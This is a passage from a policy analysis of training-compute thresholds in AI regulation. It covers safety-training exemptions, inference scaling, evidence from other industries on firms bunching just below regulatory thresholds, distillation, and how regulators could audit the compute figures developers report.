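Research labour here includes work by people and AI. Doubling the compute for experiments while labour stays the same would speed up progress by 37 per cent. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this exact equation.

Tadepalli concludes that the result favours rules that restrict R&D compute. Such rules could use a company-wide total, separate from each model's count. A regulator would then see the growth in automated research without deciding which experiment belonged to which model.

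### Safety work

Besides open resources, Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude from their otherwise broad count any work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. If this work counted, developers would have a reason to do less of it.

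Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it can itself make a model more capable and is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. Kaplan gives this view some support by crediting one stage of reinforcement learning with teaching models both to write code and to be honest and harmless. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require an auditable justification for each exemption. But an auditor would still have to judge whether, for example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably made it safer, more useful or both.

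The European Commission exempts purely diagnostic work, such as safety tests, but its guidelines count all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, including compute used to train a model to refuse requests. A developer could object that Recital 111 covers only work meant to enhance capabilities, and that refusal training has a different purpose.

Counting safety training toward the threshold probably discourages it only slightly. If safety training takes 1 per cent of a model's compute, it can push the model over the EU's upper threshold only if the total is between 10^25 and about 1.01×10^25 FLOP, so most developers have no reason to cut it to stay below the threshold.

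An exemption for safety work has a larger effect if developers can classify other work as safety work. EconoTimes reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the same July week. If the example developer classified 6 per cent of its 1.05×10^25 FLOP as safety work, its counted total would fall to 9.9×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Anthropic's figure covers research across the company, so it doesn't show what share of a single model's training would qualify.

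Proposals to slow AI development by limiting capabilities research face the same classification problem, and they define capabilities research broadly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would treat any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They add that dropping their exclusion for narrow safety work could make the definition easier to apply.

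Dean and Larsen also propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempted projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the exempted compute were actually used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work, and a company trying to hide this would word the description carefully.

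## Inference during training and after release

Developers run a model during training to produce material for it to learn from, and customers run it after release to get answers. Both uses are inference and involve the same arithmetic, but only the first helps to form the model's parameters, so the case for counting it as training compute is much stronger.

### Rollouts and self-play

Reinforcement learning depends on rollouts, the answers that a model generates for scoring. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains on every rollout. But some rollouts add little to training, because when a model's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, comparing them doesn't show which approach works better. If the developer trains on only one rollout in ten, generation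 takes 20 operations for every six used in training, or 77 per cent of the compute.

The example model's reinforcement learning took 2×10^24 FLOP. If the model was trained on one rollout in ten, generating all the rollouts took about 1.5×10^24 FLOP of that. Excluding this generation compute would lower the model's total under the European Commission's rules from 1.05×10^25 to 9×10^24 FLOP, below the EU's upper threshold.

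A developer could make this mistake by applying the standard formula, six times parameters times tokens, only to the tokens the model learned from. Erben and colleagues point out that an estimate based on chip use automatically includes the omitted work, provided it runs on hardware the developer controls. But a developer using this method can't separate the operations afterwards if a rule treats some of them differently.

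The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. A search program ran the network thousands of times, following likely moves and replies, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

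During AlphaGo Zero's training, each search for a move took about 540 times as much compute as learning from that move. The program played 29 million games against itself, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). If a game lasted 200 moves, the searches took about 3.1×10^23 FLOP and the learning about 5.8×10^20. AlphaGo Zero isn't a general-purpose model, but its search compute is above the EU's 10^23 FLOP line and its learning compute is below it.

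Language models have moved partly in this direction. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, and estimates that post-training took about 10^26 FLOP. A count that left out Grok 4's rollouts could therefore miss a large part of the total, though nobody outside xAI can say how xAI divided the compute between generating rollouts and training on them.

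The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes a separate limit for this stage. It would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The example model's reinforcement learning would exceed that limit by a factor of 20.

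### Working longer on each answer

AlphaGo Zero also shows how much inference can improve performance after training. Without search, the trained network had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search and the same parameters, it reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Users of language models can do something similar by letting a model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Search software can also explore partial solutions and drop the weak ones. Several copies of a model can work as agents that divide up a job and check each other's work.

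Drawing many answers is the easiest of these to analyse. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The gain is smaller if the 5 per cent is an average over a test in which the model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Fifty attempts then solve just under 50 per cent of the test, and further attempts add almost nothing. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying the first calculation to an average overestimates the gain. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts, which is easy for a program with automatic tests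 and much harder for a legal argument.

The best recent measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The researchers gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. Published results on one of those tests, Humanity's Last Exam, are typically based on a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The higher limits substantially raised scores on several tests, including tests of expert-level mathematics and hacking. Newer models usually gained more, so tests with a low fixed limit may increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

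In one version of the experiment, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again. Few users can check answers this reliably, so those results are probably too optimistic for ordinary work. They are more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has succeeded. The mathematics result is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only 12 problems.

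### How much training a longer answer can replace

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for reducing training compute by using more inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves about a factor of ten. They expected a tenfold saving in training compute to increase inference compute by 10 to 100 times. They thought much larger exchanges were possible where software could easily check answers.

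In an earlier version of his analysis, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turned such findings into a formula:

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

Ten times as much inference then counts as five times as much training. The 0.7 is roughly the middle of a range from 0.5 to 1. Ord drew partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so his formula doesn't independently confirm theirs.

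Ruiloba Portilla used newer data from public test results for reasoning models. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as much inference, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

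| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023 | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Ord, 2025 | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, as stated | 25 times | 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, from the token counts | 14 times | 10 times |

Tokens take more compute in models with more active parameters, however, so a ratio of tokens is not a ratio of FLOP. If the models with more training also had three times as many active parameters, each of their tokens took three times as much compute, and the smaller models would have needed about five times the inference compute, not 14. The correction is much smaller for some pairs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

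The exchange rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, but on another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Setting a single conversion rate in law would go against the caution in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, that scaling laws are regularities measured within a controlled family of experiments, "not universal physical laws".

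The amount of inference needed for a given result also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

### What Ord concludes for governance

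Ord's main worry about thresholds is that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. His formula gives a slightly lower figure, about 6×10^26. Ord first described this as "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, but in the October 2025 version of his paper he says only that it complicates such governance. He now stresses that models trained with a lot of compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with the most compute.

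Ruiloba Portilla considers the worry overstated, but the disagreement is over whether a model can make use of 10,000 times more inference, not over the exchange rate. At 25 times the inference for each tenfold saving in training, that much would still lift the 10^24 model to about 7×10^26. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off at some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training score higher at any given budget. The data are sparse and don't cover repeated sampling with a filter, one of the techniques most likely to extend the gains. Ruiloba Portilla also did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty relies on compute thresholds.

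Ord argues that models can use such large increases because OpenAI ran its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the two are different models, so training may explain part of the gap in their scores.

Ord also concludes that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks, so a new model would affect the world more slowly. He also expects stolen weights to be worth less to a thief who wanted to run a large service, since the thief would still have to pay for the inference. But someone who needed help with one dangerous project could concentrate a lot of inference on it, which would make more models good enough for that purpose. A regulator concerned about catastrophic misuse therefore can't rely much on the high cost of running a model at scale.

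### Compute per task and total compute served

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^17 FLOP to process a million tokens. If it processes that many tokens for each of 50 million tasks, the total is 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's upper threshold. But each task uses only one fifty-millionth of that total, and the model's answers do not improve as the total grows.

Very different services can reach the same total:

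| Hypothetical service | Active parameters | Tokens per task | FLOP per task | Tasks | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot | 10 billion | 1,000 | 2×10^13 | 500 billion | 10^25 |
| Coding agent | 100 billion | 1 million | 2×10^17 | 50 million | 10^25 |
| Team of research agents | 100 billion | 10 billion | 2×10^21 | 5,000 | 10^25 |

Compute per task is the relevant figure for capability. The research team uses 100 million times as much compute on a task as the chatbot does, so it is much more likely to solve a hard one. Total inference compute mainly measures use, which can also matter for risk because a flaw in a chatbot that answers 500 billion questions affects more people than the same flaw in a rarely used system. But adding that total to training compute would make a popular weak model look capable.

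The total would also keep growing after release. By the usual estimates, inference compute overtakes pre-training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on. If a regulator added the two together, a model could cross a threshold because many people used it.

AI use is growing quickly, particularly by agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, in a November 2026 headline figure, 4.6-fold growth in a year in capacity for running agents, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

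### Weights or a working system?

Life cycle practitioners face a similar problem with the use phase, the period when the owner uses the product. Suppose building one car emits 8 tonnes of greenhouse gases and driving it emits 0.2 kg per kilometre, while the figures for a second car are 12 tonnes and 0.1 kg. Over 200,000 kilometres, the first car causes 48 tonnes of emissions and the second 32. Over 20,000 kilometres, the first causes 12 tonnes and the second 14. The manufacturer knows the emissions from building the car, but has to assume how far the owner will drive.

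AI developers make a comparable choice when they decide how large a model to train. Roberts and colleagues put training and repeated sampling into one calculation and found that heavy sampling favours smaller models trained on more text. They tested models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact optimum may differ for larger ones.

Suppose two models perform equally well. One has 100 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 9×10^24 FLOP. The other has 50 billion parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Over the coding agent's 50 million tasks, the smaller model uses 5×10^24 fewer FLOP for inference, which more than offsets the extra 3×10^24 FLOP used to train it. But only the smaller model exceeds the EU's upper threshold.

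An environmental accountant adds up a car's impact over its whole life to find the total burden, but a regulator need not do the same with a model's compute. If a threshold is meant to track capability, the regulator needs to know what the model can do, and that requires a clear functional unit, which is the service to which a count relates.

A compute threshold could apply to a set of weights. Their training compute is known at release and doesn't depend on the customer, so the legal count is stable. The threshold could instead apply to a system working at a stated level of effort, such as "these weights, with a code editor and up to 10 million tokens per task", which is closer to what people use. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which adds tools and other software to a Claude model and makes it far better at programming without further training. AlphaGo Zero would count as one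 set of weights under the first definition, but as two systems of very different strength under the second.

A company that hosts its own model can enforce a maximum level of inference effort, but publishing the weights removes that control because anyone who downloads them can use as much compute as they like. For open models, a stated level of effort can therefore only describe how the model was tested.

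### Options for counting inference after release

The simplest option is to leave out inference compute used after release, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They reason that downstream users adopt the techniques that use it, so these techniques fall outside thresholds aimed at model developers. This was always only partly true, and it fits today's products poorly because developers train their models to reason at length and often sell different levels of effort themselves. Ord reports that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. The better argument for leaving it out is that training compute describes the weights, and a developer can't know in advance how every customer will run them. Erben and colleagues also accept that combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts.

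A separate threshold for compute per task would at least measure something related to capability. A regulator might, for example, require extra safeguards for any service that uses more than 10^19 FLOP on one task. The coding agent in the table would fall below that threshold and the research team above it. But the operator could split one project into 200 tasks of 10^19 FLOP each, and someone would have to decide whether to count them together. The threshold would also become outdated quickly. If a regulator had set it at 20 million tokens in April 2025 based on o4-mini's FrontierMath score, GPT-5.2 would have matched that score eight months later with well under 20 million tokens.

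Enforcing such a line would mean monitoring how people use models. *Beyond Training* rates 15 of 20 possible controls on inference as having commercial technology already in use, assuming that the provider cooperates and users have limited skill. It rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a training run.

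Converting inference into equivalent training compute would keep the measure to a single number, but that number depends heavily on the conversion rate. The example model used 6.5×10^24 FLOP in its own training. With 100 times the usual inference, it would count as 6.5×10^25 FLOP at the bottom of Ord's range, 1.6×10^26 by his formula and 6.5×10^26 at the top of the range. Only the first figure is below California's threshold. A regulator would also have to define "usual" inference, which differs between a chatbot and a coding agent.

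Ord has a more basic objection to a combined threshold. Existing thresholds single out dangerous objects, while a combined one would depend on how people use them, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He suggests keeping the count tied to the weights and setting a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. But as reasoning training becomes routine, the lower threshold would apply to almost every serious model, and the example model would be well over it.

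The last option is to use compute to decide which models to examine, and to test those models at high effort. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability across a range of inference budgets rather than as a single score. This avoids the need for an exchange rate and shows where a model's scores level off, if they do within the budgets tested. Ord says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

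High-effort tests use many tokens but little compute compared with training. Giving a model with 100 billion active parameters five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at 10 million tokens per attempt, would take about 10^21 FLOP. This is a ten-thousandth of the EU's upper threshold, although long contexts would increase the compute used. The harder problem is that testers can't try every way of organising the work. A low score at 10 million tokens doesn't rule out a higher one at 100 million, or with a better team of agents.

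For a threshold based on capability, the most defensible approach is to count inference used in training, exclude later inference, and test the model at the highest effort that customers could realistically buy. For open weights, testers would instead have to consider what a well-funded user could afford. This approach is a conclusion drawn from the evidence above, and no current threshold law requires all of it.

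### When answers become training data

The distinction between training and later use becomes unclear when a developer trains its next model on answers it has already given users. Suppose the coding agent's developer keeps the best 2 per cent of its 50 million answers for training. Generating all 50 million took 10^25 FLOP, of which the kept answers account for 2×10^23. The Commission counts discarded samples when a developer generates private synthetic data, so under a strict reading the full 10^25 could count toward the next model's total.

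That seems excessive, because customers wanted all 50 million answers and would have received them anyway. In life cycle terms, each saved answer has two uses, as a service and as training material. A reasonable rule would count all the compute behind the answers the developer kept, plus any extra compute it spent making answers more useful for training. This rule is an inference, and it would need a safeguard, because otherwise a developer could have an affiliate order millions of answers as a "customer" and count only the best.

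Ord describes how such reuse could become a loop. A developer gives a model extra inference so that it performs better, trains a new version to match that performance without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new version. AlphaGo Zero improved this way over more than a thousand rounds. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen laboratories do this successfully with language models, and he thought the loop might stall. Ruiloba Portilla found that one can't tell from public data whether laboratories are running the loop, but that falling inference costs make it more practical.

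The new version in each round can be the old model with more training or a new model that learns from the old one's answers. Under the Commission's rules, the count could depend on which method the developer uses. Suppose the base model takes 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and each of ten rounds takes 10^24 to write answers and 10^23 to learn from them. If the developer keeps training the same weights, the total reaches 1.5×10^25, above the EU's upper threshold. If it starts from new weights in every round and repeats the base training, it uses about 5.5×10^25 FLOP in total. But the exclusion for parent models removes all the earlier rounds, so the final model's count is only 5.1×10^24 FLOP.

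## How firms respond to numerical thresholds

A developer whose model is slightly above a compute threshold has more duties than one whose model is slightly below it, however similar the models are. Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, meaning a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in duties. If firms respond to a notch, unusually many end up just on the side with fewer duties and unusually few just past it. Economists can measure this pattern, called bunching, without asking firms about their motives.

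A firm has a reason to get to the easier side when

cost of getting there < cost of the duties it avoids

Suppose the example developer, whose model counts as 1.05×10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rules, expects the EU's systemic-risk duties to cost $2 million. It could bring the count down to 9.9×10^24 by doing 30 per cent less reinforcement learning. This would save it money if the weaker model lost it $500,000 in sales, but not if it lost $5 million. A firm can also get to the less regulated side of a threshold by misreporting, and then the main cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

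### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy targets get easier in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of two recent standards, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer had to meet its targets on average across the cars it sold, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step made the whole company's target easier.

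Ito and Sallee (2014; journal version 2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They counted models in 10 kg bands, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the weight thresholds, and treated any excess over the curve at a threshold as firms' response. They found 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kg and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg.

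When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the clusters, rather than those weights being popular for other reasons. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers had made about 10 per cent of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. They consider this estimate cautious because they assumed that no model had moved up by more than one step.

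The policy was meant to save fuel, but heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee estimate the harm from the added weight at $1 billion a year, based on about 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. The estimate is rough because it assumes that 10 per cent of models make up 10 per cent of sales.

The EU's one-third rule for modified models could create a similar incentive, because the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. A company that plans to add 5×10^24 FLOP to an open model would become a provider if the original took 9×10^24 FLOP, but not if it took 3×10^25. This gives the company a reason to start from the larger and probably more capable model. This is an inference from the Japanese case, and it may be that no company has chosen a base model for this reason.

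### French firms with 49 employees

When French firms reach 50 employees, they have to set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and collective dismissals become more expensive. In tax records, many more firms have 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this gap to estimate what the duties cost. They assumed that a manager would stay at 49 employees unless growing would bring in enough extra profit to cover the duties. They estimated that the smallest firm worth growing past 49 had about 59 employees. At that size the duties cost about €13,900 a year, which is close to the €13,500 in extra profit that accounting data showed from growing from 49 to 59.

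They concluded that the duties acted like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP. The GDP figure depends heavily on how far wages can adjust, and falls to 1.3 per cent if they are fully flexible.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that most of the firms at 49 employees had stopped growing. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's size from the payroll records that employers file for social security. When they used the same definition of size as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared, because many firms had declared fewer employees than they had.

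The share of firms that under-reported jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. One would expect these patterns if firms were aiming for 49, but careless form-filling can't explain them well.

Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when declared size passed 49, but barely changed when real size passed 50. The legal headcount differed from the one on the tax form and was hard to calculate, and employees and unions usually couldn't see the contracts they needed to check it. The tax figure was often the only public one, and employers faced no real penalty for getting it wrong.

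Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, because France had 2,190 inspectors and because investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But under-reporting could produce the same rise, because a firm with 52 employees that declares 49 appears to invest 6 per cent more per worker than it does.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, conclude that size-based duties may cost less than estimated in studies that assume full compliance. Firms that under-reported their size also grew about as fast as similar firms that reported 50 or more employees.

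The most recent evidence suggests a small real effect as well. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for a French government policy institute, reports that 1,213 firms declared 49 employees on their 2018 tax forms and only 537 declared 50. Payroll data again showed no marked spike, but they did show slightly more firms with 30 to 50 employees than a standard size distribution predicts, and those firms grew a little more slowly. Some managers may therefore limit hiring well before the threshold, though other causes could produce the same small excess.

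### Chips designed for an export limit

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions covered a chip if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with two products for China, the A800 and H800. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, these had slower connections than the chips they replaced, but the rules did not require Nvidia to reduce computing performance.

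This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that US officials thought such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, which supports this view.

In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, dropped its connection speed test. It kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. According to Export Compliance Daily, the new rule covered any chip with a performance score of at least 4,800, and chips scoring as low as 1,600 if they were dense enough. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one chip scoring 4,800 with three scoring 1,600. The agency also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limits, so that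 it could see what companies were selling there.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits. The US government halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). More recently, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the department had pressed staff to speed up approvals for a more powerful chip, the H200. The limits have changed for political as well as technical reasons, and the changes have not always closed gaps.

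Chinese companies barred from buying advanced chips could also rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rules took four years to cover the use of chips as well as their sale.

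### Reduction, relabelling and splitting

A firm can end up on the less strictly regulated side of a threshold in three ways, which have very different effects on the risk the regulator is worried about.

| Response | What the firm does | Examples | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | Does less of the regulated activity | French firms that hold back growth | Training a smaller model |
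| Relabelling | Does the same and reports it differently | French firms that declare 49 employees, fresh palm oil sold as used | Calling private synthetic data public |
| Splitting or moving | Puts part of the activity where the rule doesn't count it | Three small chips instead of one large one, chips rented abroad | Having a separate company do part of the training |

A real reduction in the measured quantity doesn't always reduce risk. The A800 had slower connections, but it could still train large models. Similarly, a developer might use less counted compute and make up for it with a better algorithm.

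The evidence on splitting is mixed. Mikayelyan and colleagues cite a study of French industrial firms from 1984 to 2003, which found that the firms used subcontractors to keep growing without crossing thresholds. In their own data, however, Mikayelyan and colleagues saw no sign that firms were splitting into subsidiaries. Garicano and colleagues also found the break at 50 among independent firms, so subsidiaries can't fully explain it. Splitting may be more expensive than it looks, because a divided company needs separate accounts and is harder to manage.

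Ito and Sallee summarise research on the US Clean Air Act, which found that polluting firms moved to counties with looser rules. The research did not find that firms stayed small to qualify for the act's small-firm exemption. Firms that can move may have little reason to stay small.

These cases suggest that firms choose the cheapest response. Japanese manufacturers had to change the car itself because its weight is easy to check, while French employers could under-report their headcount because nobody checked the form. Training compute seems closer to the French headcount, because outsiders can't measure it from the finished model and its definition is open to argument. If so, developers are more likely to relabel or move compute than to actually reduce it. This inference comes from other industries, and AI developers may behave differently, especially if customers or governments reward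 visible compliance.

### What is known about AI developers

There is little direct evidence that AI developers have changed their training or reporting because of a compute threshold. The available facts fit several explanations.

Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, as one would expect if the company were avoiding California's threshold. But McCandlish credited better algorithms and argued for a lower US threshold, which would be odd if the company were trying to avoid regulation. Without figures for individual models, outsiders cannot tell whether they fall just below 10^26 or far below it.

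Casper and colleagues warn that loose rules would encourage "creative compliance", but their example, DeepSeek-V3's reported cost, doesn't show a response to a threshold. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to report a low cost, and the model was below the EU's upper threshold anyway.

A bunching study of AI models would be difficult for now. Ito and Sallee had more than 1,100 vehicle configurations a year, with weights recorded to the nearest 10 kg. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. As a caveat to their forecast, they mention that regulation might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold.

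The compute figures are also too rough. If an outside estimate can be wrong by 30 per cent, a model trained with 9.5×10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 6.7×10^24 to 1.24×10^25, on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold. When Garicano and colleagues roughly tripled the measurement error in a simulation of firm sizes, the effect of the 50-employee rule became almost impossible to see in a graph.

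Both problems may ease. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and regulators could collect more accurate figures than the public has. If the EU then moved its threshold, researchers could repeat the Japanese test to see whether any cluster of models moved with it. Until then, the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think developers don't respond, particularly because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

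### Does avoiding the threshold cost capability?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. A developer might adjust its model's score on a particular test without changing much else, but it can't cut compute and keep the same abilities without changing the model's design or training method. They accept that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, and regard this as normal progress, not evasion.

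The argument works well for large cuts. A developer planning a model of 5×10^25 FLOP would have to give up four-fifths of the compute to get below the EU's upper threshold. When compute for the largest runs was growing fourfold a year, that equaled about 14 months of growth. Few leading companies would accept such a delay to avoid some testing and paperwork. If one did, its model would be less capable and would probably need less oversight.

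A developer just above the threshold gives up much less by reducing compute to get below it. The example developer's reduction from 1.05×10^25 to 9.9×10^24 FLOP is equivalent to about two weeks of growth in training compute, and users might not notice the difference. The regulator doesn't lose much either, because the model was only slightly above the threshold.

The argument fails when a developer moves compute outside the boundary instead of reducing it. Suppose a developer already has a strong teacher model and wants a new model as capable as one trained ordinarily with 2×10^25 FLOP. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, the low end of the range found earlier, training the student takes 8×10^24 FLOP. Generating the training text with the teacher takes another 10^24 FLOP.

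| Approach | Total under the Commission's rules | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model directly | 2×10^25 | As planned |
| Cut the training | 9.9×10^24 | Lower |
| Train a student on the teacher's text | 9×10^24 | About as planned |

The student stays below the threshold because the Commission doesn't count the teacher's training. At the rental price used earlier, the student also costs less, about $12.5 million compared with about $28 million for direct training. Training a new teacher just for this purpose would cost far more than it saved, but a developer that already has one can reuse it.

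Distillation saves money, so many developers would choose it even without a threshold. A regulator therefore couldn't identify evasion from the choice of method, and a rule that required proof of intent would be hard to enforce. It would be more practical to ask whether the count includes the compute that made the student model capable.

Heim and Koessler's own boundary has a similar weakness, because they would count only pre-training. If a developer spent 8×10^24 FLOP on pre-training and the same amount on reinforcement learning, their count would leave out half of the total. This weakens their claim that evasion reduces capability, because the more useful compute a rule leaves out, the less capability a developer has to give up to stay below the threshold.

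## Audits, second tests and discretionary powers

French employers could under-report their headcount because hardly anyone checked the form. A regulator that relies on a compute threshold needs a way to check the figure a developer reports. It also needs a fallback for cases where the figure is correct but the boundary rule excludes the compute that made the model capable.

### Two estimates of the same run

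The two standard ways of estimating training compute start from different records. The architecture-based method is the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, so it needs only facts about the model and its data. The hardware-based method needs facts about the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains on average. Suppose the example developer pre-trained its model for 26 days on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Multiplying these figures gives 4.5×10^24 FLOP, the same as the architecture-based figure. If the developer wrongly assumed 50 per cent utilisation, it would get 5.6×10^24 FLOP.

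Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found an average gap of a factor of 1.4. DeepSeek-V3 shows how such gaps can arise. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 10^25 FLOP. The architecture-based estimate is 3.3×10^24, which implies 33 per cent utilisation. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent would get a fairly close figure of 4×10^24. But DeepSeek did much of the training in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chips' peak speed. Assuming 40 per cent of that higher peak would give 8×10^24, or 2.4 times the architecture-based estimate.

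The hardware-based method and the formula sometimes give different results because the hardware-based method also counts steps lost in crashes and the recomputation of intermediate results. The European Commission excludes recomputation, so a developer that uses the hardware-based method has to subtract it.

Averaging the two estimates helps less than it seems to, because both methods could be wrong in the same direction. Erben and colleagues base their exemption for small operations on the 18 per cent discrepancy that remains, but that figure measures only how far the methods disagree.

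### What a 30 per cent margin means near a threshold

The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 8×10^24 FLOP may therefore have taken anything from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25, and the top of that range is above the EU's upper threshold. To be sure of staying below the threshold, a developer would need an estimate of no more than 7.7×10^24.

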